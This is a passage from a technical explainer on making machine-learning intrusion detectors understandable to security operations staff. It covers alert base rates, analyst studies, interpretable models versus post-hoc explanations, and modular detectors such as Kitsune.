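# Explainable AI and Modular Design for Cybersecurity Models

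## Why detection models are hard for security staff to understand

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Modular design, an older engineering practice, has a related purpose. It divides a system into parts with separate tasks so that a person can examine each part by itself. Both are of practical interest in cybersecurity, where organisations use machine learning to find attacks in more activity than any team could read. Staff must decide within minutes whether to act on the results, often knowing little more than that a model flagged something.

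Those staff usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Most SOCs run around the clock, and a typical team has only two to ten people, according to Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*

### From a log entry to a decision

Firewalls, servers and office computers send records of their activity to a central platform called the SIEM (security information and event management). The SIEM puts the records into a common format, adds context and checks them against a set of rules. An alert follows when a rule matches or when a detector's score passes a threshold. A detector here is any model that scores activity as benign or malicious. An analyst then triages the alert by dismissing, investigating or escalating it.

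Larger SOCs divide this work among tiers of analysts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers, in which tier 1 analysts do the triage, tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for threats. At the European SOC that Moosmann and colleagues studied, an analyst moves between the SIEM, a case-management system and a database that lists the organisation's machines, their roles and their owners. Written procedures called playbooks set out the steps for handling an alert.

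Ordinary detection rules raised every alarm in that study. Machine learning models that raise alerts reach their scores in quite different ways. A boosted-tree model adds the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, with each new tree fitted to the errors of the ones before it. It suits tabular data such as flows, which are summary records of single network connections (duration, bytes, packet timing). An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record and then rebuilds it. Engineers train it on ordinary activity, so it rebuilds ordinary records well, and a large rebuilding error is the alarm signal. Sequence models, including recurrent networks and transformers, process events in order, such as the log lines from one server, and give a high score when the next event is improbable given their training.

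Language models are very large sequence models trained on text. They can score a log line or an email, but most of the uses that Ndichu and colleagues describe come after the alert: summarising incidents, drafting playbooks and helping analysts investigate, in some systems as agents that run queries. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on designing better detection rules, points to other models that classify, rank or group alerts after a rule has fired. An analyst may therefore receive a plain rule-based alert whose place in the queue depends on a model that nobody on the shift can interpret.

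### A workstation with many short connections

Suppose a boosted-tree detector scores the flows on an office network. For every flow it uses the flow's own measurements, together with some figures for the sending machine over the previous five minutes. One morning it flags a run of flows from a single workstation. The SIEM groups them into one alert, with a score of 0.97 against a threshold of 0.90. The figures, invented for illustration, look like this:

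| Feature (previous five minutes) | This workstation | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| Different destinations contacted | 180 | 12 |
| Median connection duration | 0.2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Median bytes sent per connection | 120 | 4,000 |
| Connections with no reply | 70% | 3% |

An intruder who has taken over a machine can scan the network for others to attack. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case of scanning from a compromised account at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Only 22 of the 163,878 alerts were related to that attack.

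Legitimate software can produce the same pattern. Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 analysts six cases, including a scheduled scan in which an internal server checked machines for known weaknesses and set off 15 alerts. All 12 analysts correctly dismissed the scan, and eight gave the right reason, using the asset database and the scanner's identifier. The workstation in the example has no such entry. An administrator may be running an inventory tool from her desk, or an intruder may have her password, and the four features do not distinguish between these possibilities.

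### Size, inputs and scores

Detection models are hard to understand partly because of their size. A decision tree four levels deep makes four comparisons before it gives an answer, and an analyst can read all of them. A boosted model with 500 trees, each six levels deep, makes 3,000 comparisons for a single flow and has up to 32,000 end points that can each add a small amount to the score. Each comparison is simple, but nobody can follow 3,000 of them during triage. Neural networks are even harder to understand because a single weight rarely means anything by itself.

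A single malware file can also be enormous, amounting to a sequence of billions of tokens, according to *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026), a position paper written partly at the security company CrowdStrike. A transformer compares every token with every other, so its memory use grows with the square of the input's length.

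A small model can be just as hard to understand if its inputs do not match events that an analyst recognises. Analysts think in terms of logins, file copies and backups, whereas a feature may be the variance of the gaps between packets. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave the wider problem its usual name, the semantic gap, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), their critique of machine learning for intrusion detection. A detector finds that activity departs from a learned pattern, but the operator needs to know what the activity means for the organisation. In *SoK* (2022), a review of explainable machine learning in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues found an extreme version of this problem in studies where researchers had replaced the feature names with integers, so that an otherwise readable model could not be understood.

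Security staff may also need information from outside the network data to understand an event. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), an analyst recalls that the team was once misled by a lack of traffic on Fridays, which was due to the customer's different working week.

A detector gives a score, such as 0.97, without a reason, and staff can easily mistake the score for the probability that a flow is malicious. Suppose a developer trains a detector on data in which half the flows are attacks, and 99 of every 100 flows scoring 0.99 are malicious. The detector is then used on a network where one flow in 10,000 is malicious, so there are 9,999 benign flows for every attack instead of one. Even if attacks and benign flows look exactly as they did in training, the odds that a flow scoring 0.99 is malicious fall from 99 to 1 in favour to about 101 to 1 against, so roughly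 one such flow in a hundred is an attack.

### How many alerts are real

The same arithmetic governs the whole queue. Take a network with 1,000,000 flows a day, 100 of them malicious, and a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign flows. It catches 99 of the 100 malicious flows. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000. If each flagged flow is one alert, the SOC receives about 1,099 alerts and 99 of them are real. Bayes' theorem gives the same figure:

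P(attack | alert) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09, or 9%

A better detection rate hardly moves this result, whereas a lower false-alarm rate moves it a great deal:

| Attacks detected | Benign flows flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
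| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this reasoning to a small site with 1,000,000 audit records and two intrusions a day, where each intrusion leaves about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion record would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them.

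Yang and colleagues counted real alerts rather than assuming frequencies as Axelsson did. About 0.01% of some 14 million alerts at NCSA between December 2020 and July 2022 came from true attacks. The alerts came from Zeek, a network monitor, so the figure describes a SOC's workload, not the error rate of a learned detector.

Security staff have little time to investigate alerts that come without reasons. Moosmann and colleagues allowed their analysts about five minutes per case. At that pace, a day's 1,099 alerts take 92 hours, or more than 11 eight-hour shifts. Grouping related flows shortens the queue, but analysts must still decide on whatever remains. When an alert gives no reason, the analyst must work out from the raw logs what the detector responded to before judging whether it was an attack. Across 1,099 alerts, each extra minute per alert adds 18 hours to the day's work.

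Analysts often cannot finish that reconstruction in the time they have. The 12 participants classified 60 of 72 cases correctly but correctly explained only 22. Many complained of missing information, although nearly all of what they asked for was in the logs or the asset database. The exercise was short and covered a single SOC, but it suggests that access to the data is not enough for analysts to explain a case.

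### What SOC staff say about false alarms

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their monitoring tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the paper's title comes from one analyst's remark about his own SOC's alarms, not from a measurement.

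When the interviewers pressed the point, several participants distinguished a false alarm, where no security event took place, from a benign trigger, where the rule correctly matched activity that had a legitimate reason. For example, a rule that finds outdated versions of Java works correctly but fires constantly at a company that has decided to keep them. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that benign triggers make up most of what analysts call false positives. An earlier interview study had found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a serious problem, and loose use of the term may account for some of the disagreement between the two studies.

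At NCSA, Yang and colleagues classed 49% of the alerts as benign triggers and 27% as failed attack attempts. They could not establish a reason for the remaining 24%. Seeing what the detector responded to helps an analyst recognise a false alarm, but to recognise a benign trigger the analyst needs facts about the organisation, such as the workstation's role or a record of planned maintenance.

The interviewees also complained of alarms they could not interpret. Commercial tools often came with a one-sentence description, and the vendor kept the detection logic secret. One incident responder said he could not respect an alarm "if you don't tell me the reason you fire". Others said they went back to the raw packets to find out what a signature had matched, which fails when the traffic is encrypted. Alahmadi and colleagues accordingly included explainability among the five properties they recommended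 for alarms, along with reliability, analytical support, context and transferability between organisations.

Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools, so these complaints mostly concern conventional products. Vendors could make those products much easier to understand by publishing their detection rules, but publishing all 500 trees of a boosted model would help an analyst very little. The sample also leans heavily towards British SOCs in the security industry, which the researchers reached through existing contacts.

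### What is particular to security

Many fields use models that people struggle to read, but in security there is also an opponent trying to avoid detection. An intruder who suspects that the number of destinations matters can spread the same scan over a day, so that the workstation's count for any five minutes looks ordinary. Malware authors pad their files to make analysis harder, as Raff and colleagues describe. Nadeem and colleagues count attackers among the users of explanations, since a clear account of what a detector relies on also shows how to avoid it.

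Ordinary traffic also changes, or drifts, for harmless reasons. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues in an interview about a sudden flood of ICMP traffic, the messages that network devices use to test connections and report errors. The SOC investigated, but the networking team at the next desks couldn't explain the traffic. It came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the SOC. A detector trained the month before would have had no examples of this traffic.

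Developers need correct labels to train and test a model, but these are scarce. Raff and colleagues report that an experienced analyst can take hours or weeks to label one program file, while a radiologist labels a scan in 16 minutes at most, and skilled analysts may still disagree about the label. Yang and colleagues had only 11 true attacks from four years of alerts. When labels are few or doubtful, it is easier for a model to learn shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with attacks.

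A missed attack can also cost far more than a false alarm. In the example of 1,000,000 flows, a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate but would catch no attacks. An alert is worth checking when the chance that it is real, multiplied by the loss from ignoring a real one, exceeds the cost of the check. If that chance is 9% and a check takes five minutes, the loss need only be about 11 times the cost of the analyst's time. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate of $4.88 million for the average data breach. Few alerts lead to a loss that large, but the gap is so wide that almost every check looks worthwhile, and the SOC has far too few hours to do them all. Lowering the threshold to miss fewer attacks makes the queue longer. Cutting off machines automatically would save time, but most SOCs avoid it because a false alarm would interrupt somebody's work. Some attacks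 also raise no alert at all. Yang and colleagues counted only seven of the 11 attacks that did.

### The two proposed remedies

Explanation is the more common proposal, and it takes two forms. An interpretable model is one whose computation a person can follow, such as a short decision tree or a small set of rules. It is meant to show the analyst the actual steps that led to the score. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain a complex model's output after training. It is meant to give the analyst a reason while keeping the complex model and whatever accuracy it has.

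There are several types of post-hoc explanation. An attribution divides the score among the features; for the workstation, it might assign most of the 0.97 to the 180 destinations. A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the output. For instance, the score would have stayed under 0.90 if there had been fewer than 60 destinations. A surrogate model is a simple model trained to copy the complex one in a form people can understand. Nadeem and colleagues also distinguish local explanations, which cover one output, from global explanations, which describe the model's behaviour across all the data.

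Modular design splits the detector into modules, each with its own inputs, task and output. One module might look only for scanning and another for unusual logins, while a further component, the gate, decides how much each module counts for a given input. In principle, the workstation's alert would be labelled "scanning", and engineers could test or replace the scanning module without rebuilding the rest. Alahmadi and colleagues recommended a similar approach, in which developers train narrow models, each on one kind of malicious behaviour, and combine their predictions. They expected this to make detection easier to explain, but did not build or test such a system.

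A modular detector can still contain modules that are hard to interpret. If the scanning module is a boosted model with 500 trees, for example, the analyst can see that this module raised the score but not how. Designers can address this by building the module as a short decision tree or by applying a post-hoc explanation method to that module alone.

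## Deciding what must be explained and whether a simpler model will do

Before building an explainable detector, a team should decide who needs an explanation and why. It can then check whether a model simple enough for people to read would detect attacks well enough. Nadeem and colleagues reviewed 75 security studies and found that 17 did not specify who the explanations were for. Six more treated the analyst who uses a model and the engineer who builds it as the same person.

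### Who needs an explanation

Nadeem and colleagues name three groups with an interest in explanations: model users, who act on a running model's output; model designers, who build and check it; and adversaries, who want to evade or copy it. They also list four objectives: to help users decide, to check the model, to check the explanations, and to attack. Most of the studies (58%) aimed to help users, but only 14% of the literature included a user study. These user studies had a median of eight participants.

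A SOC needs a finer division because triage analysts and incident responders are both model users but have different questions and amounts of time. The table applies this division to the earlier alert, in which a workstation contacted 180 destinations in five minutes and received a score of 0.97.

| Role | Question about the workstation | Explanation that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Triage analyst | Should I dismiss this, investigate it or escalate it? | The two or three measurements that raised the score, with their usual values and the machine's entry in the asset database |
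| Incident responder | What happened before and after, and on which machines? | A timeline that joins this alert to logins, file transfers and other alerts |
| Detection engineer | Did the model respond to scanning or to an accident of the training data? | A view of the whole model, with attributions for a batch of its errors |
| Auditor | Which model raised the alert, and can I reproduce the result? | A stored record of the model version, threshold, inputs and explanation |

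One display will rarely serve all four. An attribution, for example, helps the engineer but does not show the analyst what the machine is used for.

### What practitioners ask for

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners about four sample explanations: the most important features, the model's confidence, similar past examples, and the flagged history of the same file or machine. At least 14 thought each would help, though for different purposes. Ten participants wanted to check whether the model was correct, and nine wanted to understand the security event. Several would use a confidence figure to check the model, but nobody mentioned using it to understand an event. One manager compared a machine-learning alert to a car's check engine light, which leaves the driver to work out what is wrong.

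Some participants thought explanations could do harm. A security engineer worried that a wrong explanation might lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack. A manager doubted the value of suggested actions because the manager's SOC already had approved playbooks, which the suggestions might contradict.

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, collected 248 survey responses from SOC staff and interviewed 24 people across the three analyst tiers. Interviewees asked for short summaries, recognisable signs of attack such as a known malicious domain, and clear next steps. They also wanted facts about their own organisation and links between alerts that might belong to one attack. They rarely mentioned using detailed feature scores during live work. Tier 1 analysts preferred brief output, tier 2 analysts preferred an account of how events were connected, and tier 3 analysts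 wanted to see the model's internals and its uncertainty.

The two studies differ on feature highlights, which 15 of Mink and colleagues' 18 participants expected to find helpful. The results may differ because seven of those participants were managers and only two were security analysts, whereas Rastogi and colleagues recruited people who did triage or investigations themselves. Neither sample is representative. Rastogi and colleagues recruited partly through participants' contacts, and only four of their interviewees worked at tier 3, so the claim about what senior analysts need has little support.

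Both studies mostly measured preferences, and people may like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions. Rastogi and colleagues found that participants would accept a less accurate model if its explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This is a risk for a SOC, because a persuasive explanation can hide a weak detector. The same paper reports that explanations adapted to the analyst's role cut average triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, but doesn't give the number of participants. Experiments on operators' decisions, covered later, are better evidence of whether explanations help.

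### Writing the requirement

"The model must be explainable" is a poor requirement because nobody can test it. A useful one describes a person, a task and a result. For the workstation, a SOC might write:

> For each alert from the network detector, a tier 1 analyst sees at most three measurements that raised the score, each in ordinary units beside its usual value. The analyst also sees the machine's role and any planned maintenance. In a trial on 50 past alerts, analysts choose the right action for at least 45, spend no more than five minutes on each alert, and dismiss no real attack.

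The numbers are invented, and each SOC would set its own. The engineer and the auditor need separate requirements. The team should also decide who must not see an explanation. One manager told Mink and colleagues about wanting to redact details before showing explanations to customers. Extra displays also take time to learn. Nadeem and colleagues cite a simple tool that plotted errors and listed the main anomalies, and analysts took up to a full day to get used to it.

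A limit on false alarms belongs in the same document, because explanations can't make up for a detector that produces too many. Most participants in Mink and colleagues' study regarded classification accuracy as a key obstacle to adopting machine learning, and some said that customers would throw out a tool with too many false positives.

### Whether the law requires an explanation

Researchers sometimes call explainability a legal duty, which is too broad a claim for a detector in a SOC. Nadeem and colleagues, for example, write that regulated fields do not allow black-box models (models whose workings people cannot follow) without explanations, and they refer to a European "right to explanation".

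The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who deploy a high-risk system be able to interpret its output. High-risk systems include safety components used to manage critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. Under Recital 55, however, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. A detector that only monitors a power company's network for intruders is therefore not high-risk on that ground.

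The exclusion is limited because it comes from a recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, and it concerns only safety components. If an employer also used the detector's scores to evaluate staff behaviour, the system could fall under the Act's separate employment category. The high-risk duties do not yet apply, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

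Nadeem and colleagues report that courts do not admit a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can justify how it relates to the case. That is a good reason to keep the auditor's record, regardless of what the AI Act requires.

### Three kinds of model that people can read

The next step is to check whether an interpretable model meets the requirement. Shallow decision trees, rule lists and additive models are the usual candidates for tabular data such as network flows. The examples below use invented models of the workstation's traffic.

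To read a **shallow tree**, the analyst starts at the top, answers each question and follows the matching branch. Suppose the first question is whether the machine contacted more than 100 destinations. If it did, the next is whether more than half of the connections had no reply, and then whether the median connection lasted under one second. The workstation meets all three conditions and reaches an end point where 97% of the training flows were malicious, which gives the score of 0.97. The analyst can follow the other branches to see how the model would treat a different flow. Nadeem and colleagues point out that this is very hard to do from post-hoc attributions, which do not show what would happen if a value changed slightly.

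Trees quickly become too large for this. Each extra level can double the number of end points, so a tree with four levels has up to 16 and one with ten has up to 1,024.

A **rule list** puts its conditions in order, and the first one that matches decides the result:

1. If the machine is a registered scanner, classify the flow as benign.
2. Otherwise, if the machine contacted more than 100 destinations and over half of the connections had no reply, classify it as malicious.
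3. Otherwise, if the machine sent more than 5 GB to a new destination, classify it as malicious.
4. Otherwise, classify it as benign.

A rule list resembles a SOC's handwritten rules, but an algorithm learns the conditions and their order from data. The word "otherwise" makes long lists hard to read because, to understand rule 12, the reader has to remember that the previous 11 did not apply.

An **additive model** gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. For a score p, the formula is:

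log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here b is a constant, x₁ is the value of the first feature, and f₁ is the curve that turns this value into a contribution. Engineers can plot every curve and inspect it. For the workstation, the sum might look like this:

| Term | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | −6.0 |
| Different destinations contacted | 180 | +4.1 |
| Connections with no reply | 70% | +2.9 |
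| Median connection duration | 0.2 seconds | +1.4 |
| Median bytes sent per connection | 120 | +1.1 |
| Total | | 3.5 |

A total of 3.5 gives a score of 1 / (1 + e^−3.5), or 0.97. The alert threshold of 0.90 corresponds to a total of about 2.2. If the destinations curve gives +2.8 at 60 destinations, a workstation that contacted 60 would score almost exactly 0.90. An analyst can work this out with a calculator.

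*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes a modern version, Microsoft Research's explainable boosting machine. It learns its curves with boosted trees, the technique used in the 500-tree detector described earlier, but keeps each feature's contribution separate. Each explanation is exact because the analyst reads the same numbers that the model adds up to make its prediction.

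The curves still need careful reading. A purely additive model cannot learn that 180 destinations are normal for a server but not for a workstation unless designers add a term that combines device type and number of destinations. When features rise together, as the number of destinations and the share of connections with no reply do during a scan, training can divide their combined effect between the two curves in several ways with almost no change in the score.

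### Rudin's case for using them

Cynthia Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for choosing interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that people making serious decisions should use these models instead of relying on explanations of complex ones.

Rudin's central objection is that an explanation of a complex model cannot be completely faithful to it. If it were, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler account must therefore be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. An explanation can even predict the outputs correctly while giving false reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a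 rule based on race could imitate the model fairly well, although the model never uses race. Similarly, a surrogate in a SOC might attribute alerts to the hour of the day when the detector uses traffic volume.

This objection works best against attempts to copy a whole model. A statement about one alert can be true without reproducing everything else the model does. For example, an engineer can rerun the detector to check the claim that the score would fall below 0.90 with fewer than 60 destinations. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) favours boosted trees partly because SHAP, a common attribution method, can compute exact attributions for them. But an exact attribution is still a summary that doesn't show how 500 trees would score the next flow.

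Rudin also argues that people find it hard to combine a black box's output with what they know from elsewhere. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, does not account for how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. Similarly, suppose a security analyst learns that the workstation belongs to a network administrator. The additive model above has no term for the machine's role, so the analyst can see that this is new evidence. With a 500-tree model that has many inputs, the analyst may not know whether the score already reflects it.

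Complicated models are also more likely to receive bad data. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If each were wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 73% of cases would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). A detector that uses many log fields has a similar problem when a sensor fails or a software update changes a format. Engineers who have added a separate explanation model then have two models to troubleshoot.

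### When a readable model stops being readable

The usual objection to simpler models is that security data has too many features for them to work. CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used collection of simulated attacks, has 80 features for each flow. An additive model that used all of them would have 80 curves, and including a term for every pair would add another 3,160. Rudin accepts that size matters and cites the finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Nadeem and colleagues criticise one intrusion-detection study for calling its decision tree interpretable when it apparently did not limit the tree's size.

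Even short rules can be hard to follow if somebody else wrote them. Mink and colleagues found that practitioners did not always consider rules easier to interpret than machine learning, especially when the rules were complex. One manager described analysts searching for the author of a detection rule to ask what it meant. A researcher reported checking rules and learned models in much the same way, by running them on historical data.

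Designers can limit a tree to four levels or an additive model to ten features, and they can choose features that analysts recognise. This will not work for every input. Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for structured data with meaningful features. A table of connection counts can meet that condition, but somebody would first have to turn the raw bytes of a program file into measurements such as "requests permission to read messages".

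Participants in Mink and colleagues' study thought that rule-based tools were easier to evade, because an intruder could send a lot of traffic and infer the rules from the responses. A short tree carries the same risk. The SOC can keep its thresholds confidential and limit how often an outsider can test them, but if a detector depends on three comparisons, the attacker has only three things to change. Few participants seemed troubled by the risk of evasion, and only four of the 18 gave resistance to attack as a reason for choosing a tool.

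### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. In her work predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, correcting the data and training again. She also cites a list of three rules, based only on age and past crimes, that predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Neither case involved intruders who change their behaviour to avoid detection, so security needs its own comparisons.

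Ables, Kirby and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems Using Competitive Learning Techniques*, report a loss of 1 to 3 percentage points. They used self-organising maps, which are grids of nodes that each hold a typical record. During training, the node closest to a record moves closer still. The model then labels a new record according to the node it most resembles, and an analyst can see which measurements match. The most accurate version adds further maps beneath the first to capture finer differences. The results on CIC-IDS-2017 were as follows:

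| Model | Accuracy | Benign traffic flagged | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One map of fixed size | 79.4% | 19.0% | 1 |
| One map that grows | 94.6% | 4.3% | 1 |
| Hierarchy of maps | 96.7% | 2.8% | 16,894 |
| Pruned hierarchy | 95.7% | 3.5% | 119 |
| Neural networks from other papers | 97.4–99.6% | 0.5–1.0% | – |

The apparently small loss has a large effect on false alarms. On the network of 1,000,000 flows a day used earlier, the readable model's rate of 2.8% would produce about 28,000 false alerts a day, more than five times the 5,000 produced at a rate of 0.5%, though no SOC could handle even the lower number.

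The full hierarchy is also barely readable, since nobody can inspect 16,894 maps. Pruning it to 119 maps raises the false-alarm rate to 3.5%. Ables and colleagues also took the neural networks' results from other publications, which used different features, so the model type may not account for the whole difference. On NSL-KDD, an older benchmark, the full hierarchy reached 98.2% accuracy and beat one of the four neural networks.

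Nadeem and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a boosted-tree model and a decision tree of only nine nodes on the same data. They used CTU-13, which contains traffic from virtual machines infected with real malware. They scored both models by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on malicious and benign flows, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Features available | Boosted trees | Nine-node tree | Difference |
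|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.4% | 83.6% | 2.8 points |
| Without start time and source port | 74.4% | 58.1% | 16.3 points |

Both models were relying on shortcuts, so the first row supports Rudin less than it seems to. The start time reflected when somebody captured the traffic, and the infected lab machines happened to use a small set of source ports. Neither pattern would help on another network. When the researchers removed start time and source port, the small tree did little better than guessing.

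Nadeem and colleagues found that removing the shortcuts made the gap almost six times as wide. This result counts against their expectation that the trade-off would be milder in security than in other fields, which rested partly on how common shortcuts are. However, they tested only one dataset and one very small tree, and did not include an additive model in the comparison. The remaining features were mostly basic ones such as duration and byte counts, and none resembled the five-minute count of destinations that makes the workstation stand out. Rudin would presumably respond to the 58.1% by designing better features and training again. That might well close much of the gap, but the experiment did not test it.

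Newer papers do not always compare complex models with simpler ones. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection* cites results on CIC-IDS-2017 in which XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, had a macro F1 score of 0.97, a random forest 0.95 and a support vector machine 0.92. Macro F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms and gives every class equal weight. The cited results do not include a short tree or an additive model. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* describes explainable boosting machines as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost and random forests, but this is a general claim that a security team should test on its own traffic.

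### A rule for deciding

The evidence does not justify a general preference for either type of model, but it does suggest how a team should choose:

1. **Remove doubtful features.** Leave out anything that would lose its meaning on another network or in another month, such as start times. Give the remaining features names that an analyst would recognise.
2. **Train both types of model on the same data.** Use a complex model as the benchmark, and compare it with a shallow tree, a rule list and an additive model. Train on earlier weeks and test on later ones.
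3. **Fix the number of false alarms.** Decide how many the SOC can investigate in a day, then set each model's threshold to produce that number.
4. **Count the intrusions that each model misses.** A single intrusion may produce hundreds of flows, and the SOC may need to catch only one of them.
5. **Choose the readable model if its extra misses are tolerable.** If they are not, study its errors, improve the features and train it again. Keep the complex model only if an important gap remains.

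Suppose the SOC can investigate 100 false alerts a day, which allows each model to flag 0.01% of benign flows. At that setting, the boosted model catches 90 of the day's 100 malicious flows and the additive model catches 86. If the four extra missed flows are part of intrusions that the additive model detected through other flows, the SOC loses very little by choosing the additive model. If they are the only trace of a separate intrusion, the boosted model is probably worth the effort of explaining.

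How readable a model must be depends on the decision it makes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions unless it is absolutely necessary, and suggests that it probably never is. In a SOC, a model that only reorders the queue can be harder to read than one that disconnects a hospital's servers. For raw program code or free text, a team may find no readable model that comes close to the benchmark. It should then keep the complex model and set aside resources to produce and test post-hoc explanations.

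## Building a detector from modules and checking what each module does

A team that must keep a complex detector can still divide it into modules. How much this helps depends on where the designers draw the boundaries and whether each module does what its name suggests.

### Four ways to divide a detector

Designers can divide a detector by stage, data source, attack type or level of aggregation. The table applies each division to the workstation that contacted 180 destinations in five minutes.

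| Division | Possible modules | What the analyst can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | A fast filter that discards ordinary flows, then a slower classifier for the rest | How far the flow got before something flagged it |
| Data source | One module each for network flows, login records and running programs | Which records contain the evidence |
| Attack type | One module each for scanning, password guessing and data theft | What kind of attack to check for |
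| Level of aggregation | One module each for single requests, all requests to a server, and the whole machine | Which part of the traffic to look at |

*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier detector that sends every packet through a general anomaly model. Packets that look unusual then go to a set of neural networks, each trained to recognise one attack.

Dividing a detector by attack type gives its modules the names analysts find easiest to use, but developers need labelled examples of each type, and these are scarce. A new kind of attack may also fit none of the modules. Dividing by data source avoids this problem and matches how SOCs already store their records, so engineers can tell which module a broken sensor will affect. Systems of several language-model agents are also modular, and a later section covers them.

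### Small autoencoders for groups of features

Mirsky and colleagues designed Kitsune to run on cheap routers and to learn from a network's own traffic without labels. It handles one packet at a time:

1. Kitsune calculates 23 statistics about the sender's recent traffic and the traffic between the two machines, such as packet rate, average size and the delay between packets. It repeats this for five periods, from a tenth of a second to a minute, which gives 115 features.
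2. During training, it measures the correlation between every pair of features and groups those that rise and fall together. The user sets the largest group size, for example ten.
3. Each group gets its own small autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild ordinary values of those features.
4. A final autoencoder takes the rebuilding errors of all the small ones as its input and learns which combinations of errors are normal. Its own rebuilding error is the anomaly score.
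5. Kitsune raises an alert if the score exceeds the highest one from training, multiplied by a margin that the user chooses.

The rebuilding error is the root mean square of the differences between the original values x and the rebuilt values x̂:

error = √( (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² )

If an autoencoder receives 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and returns 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the error is √(0.6² / 3), or about 0.35.

The final autoencoder is more sensitive than a sum of the errors. Suppose the errors for two groups are usually about 0.1 each, and a nightly backup raises both to 0.4. An attack raises one to 0.4 and leaves the other at 0.1. A sum would rank the backup (0.8) above the attack (0.5). The final autoencoder has learned that the two errors normally rise together, so it can give the attack the higher score.

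This also makes the score harder to explain. Because the score is not a sum of the small errors, an analyst needs a separate attribution method, such as the Shapley values described in a later section, to work out how much each group contributed. The groups also have no names. They depend on correlations in the local traffic during training, so two sites may have different groups.

Mirsky and colleagues divided the network to make it faster and did not claim that the division would help analysts. On a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer, a version with 35 small autoencoders processed about 5,400 packets a second, while a version with one large autoencoder processed about 1,000.

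Dividing the features into groups sometimes reduces accuracy. Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on nine attacks, including floods against security cameras and a Mirai malware infection. They advise users who value detection above speed to set the group size close to one or close to the total number of features. With one feature per group, the final autoencoder does almost all the detection, and with every feature in one group, there is only one module. Either way, Kitsune behaves much like a single large network. Groups of up to ten features occasionally gave better results.

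### Finding the servers that made a machine look infected

*Discriminative models for multi-instance problems with tree-structure* (Pevný and Somol, 2017) divides a detector by level of aggregation. The detector is meant to find infected computers from their web traffic. Even an experienced analyst can rarely tell whether malware or a person made a particular request, since malware may visit google.com just to check that it has a connection, but it is much easier to tell whether the computer as a whole is infected.

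They therefore used multiple-instance learning, in which each training example is a collection of items and only the collection has a label. Their collections have two levels, because a computer contacts several servers and sends several requests to each. The network processes five minutes of traffic as follows:

1. A layer of 40 artificial neurons turns the 36 measurements of each request, such as the length of the address, into 40 numbers.
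2. A pooling step combines the requests to each server, by taking either the average or the maximum of each number. Every server now has one list of 40 numbers, however many requests it received.
3. Another layer processes the server lists, and a second pooling step combines them into one list for the computer.
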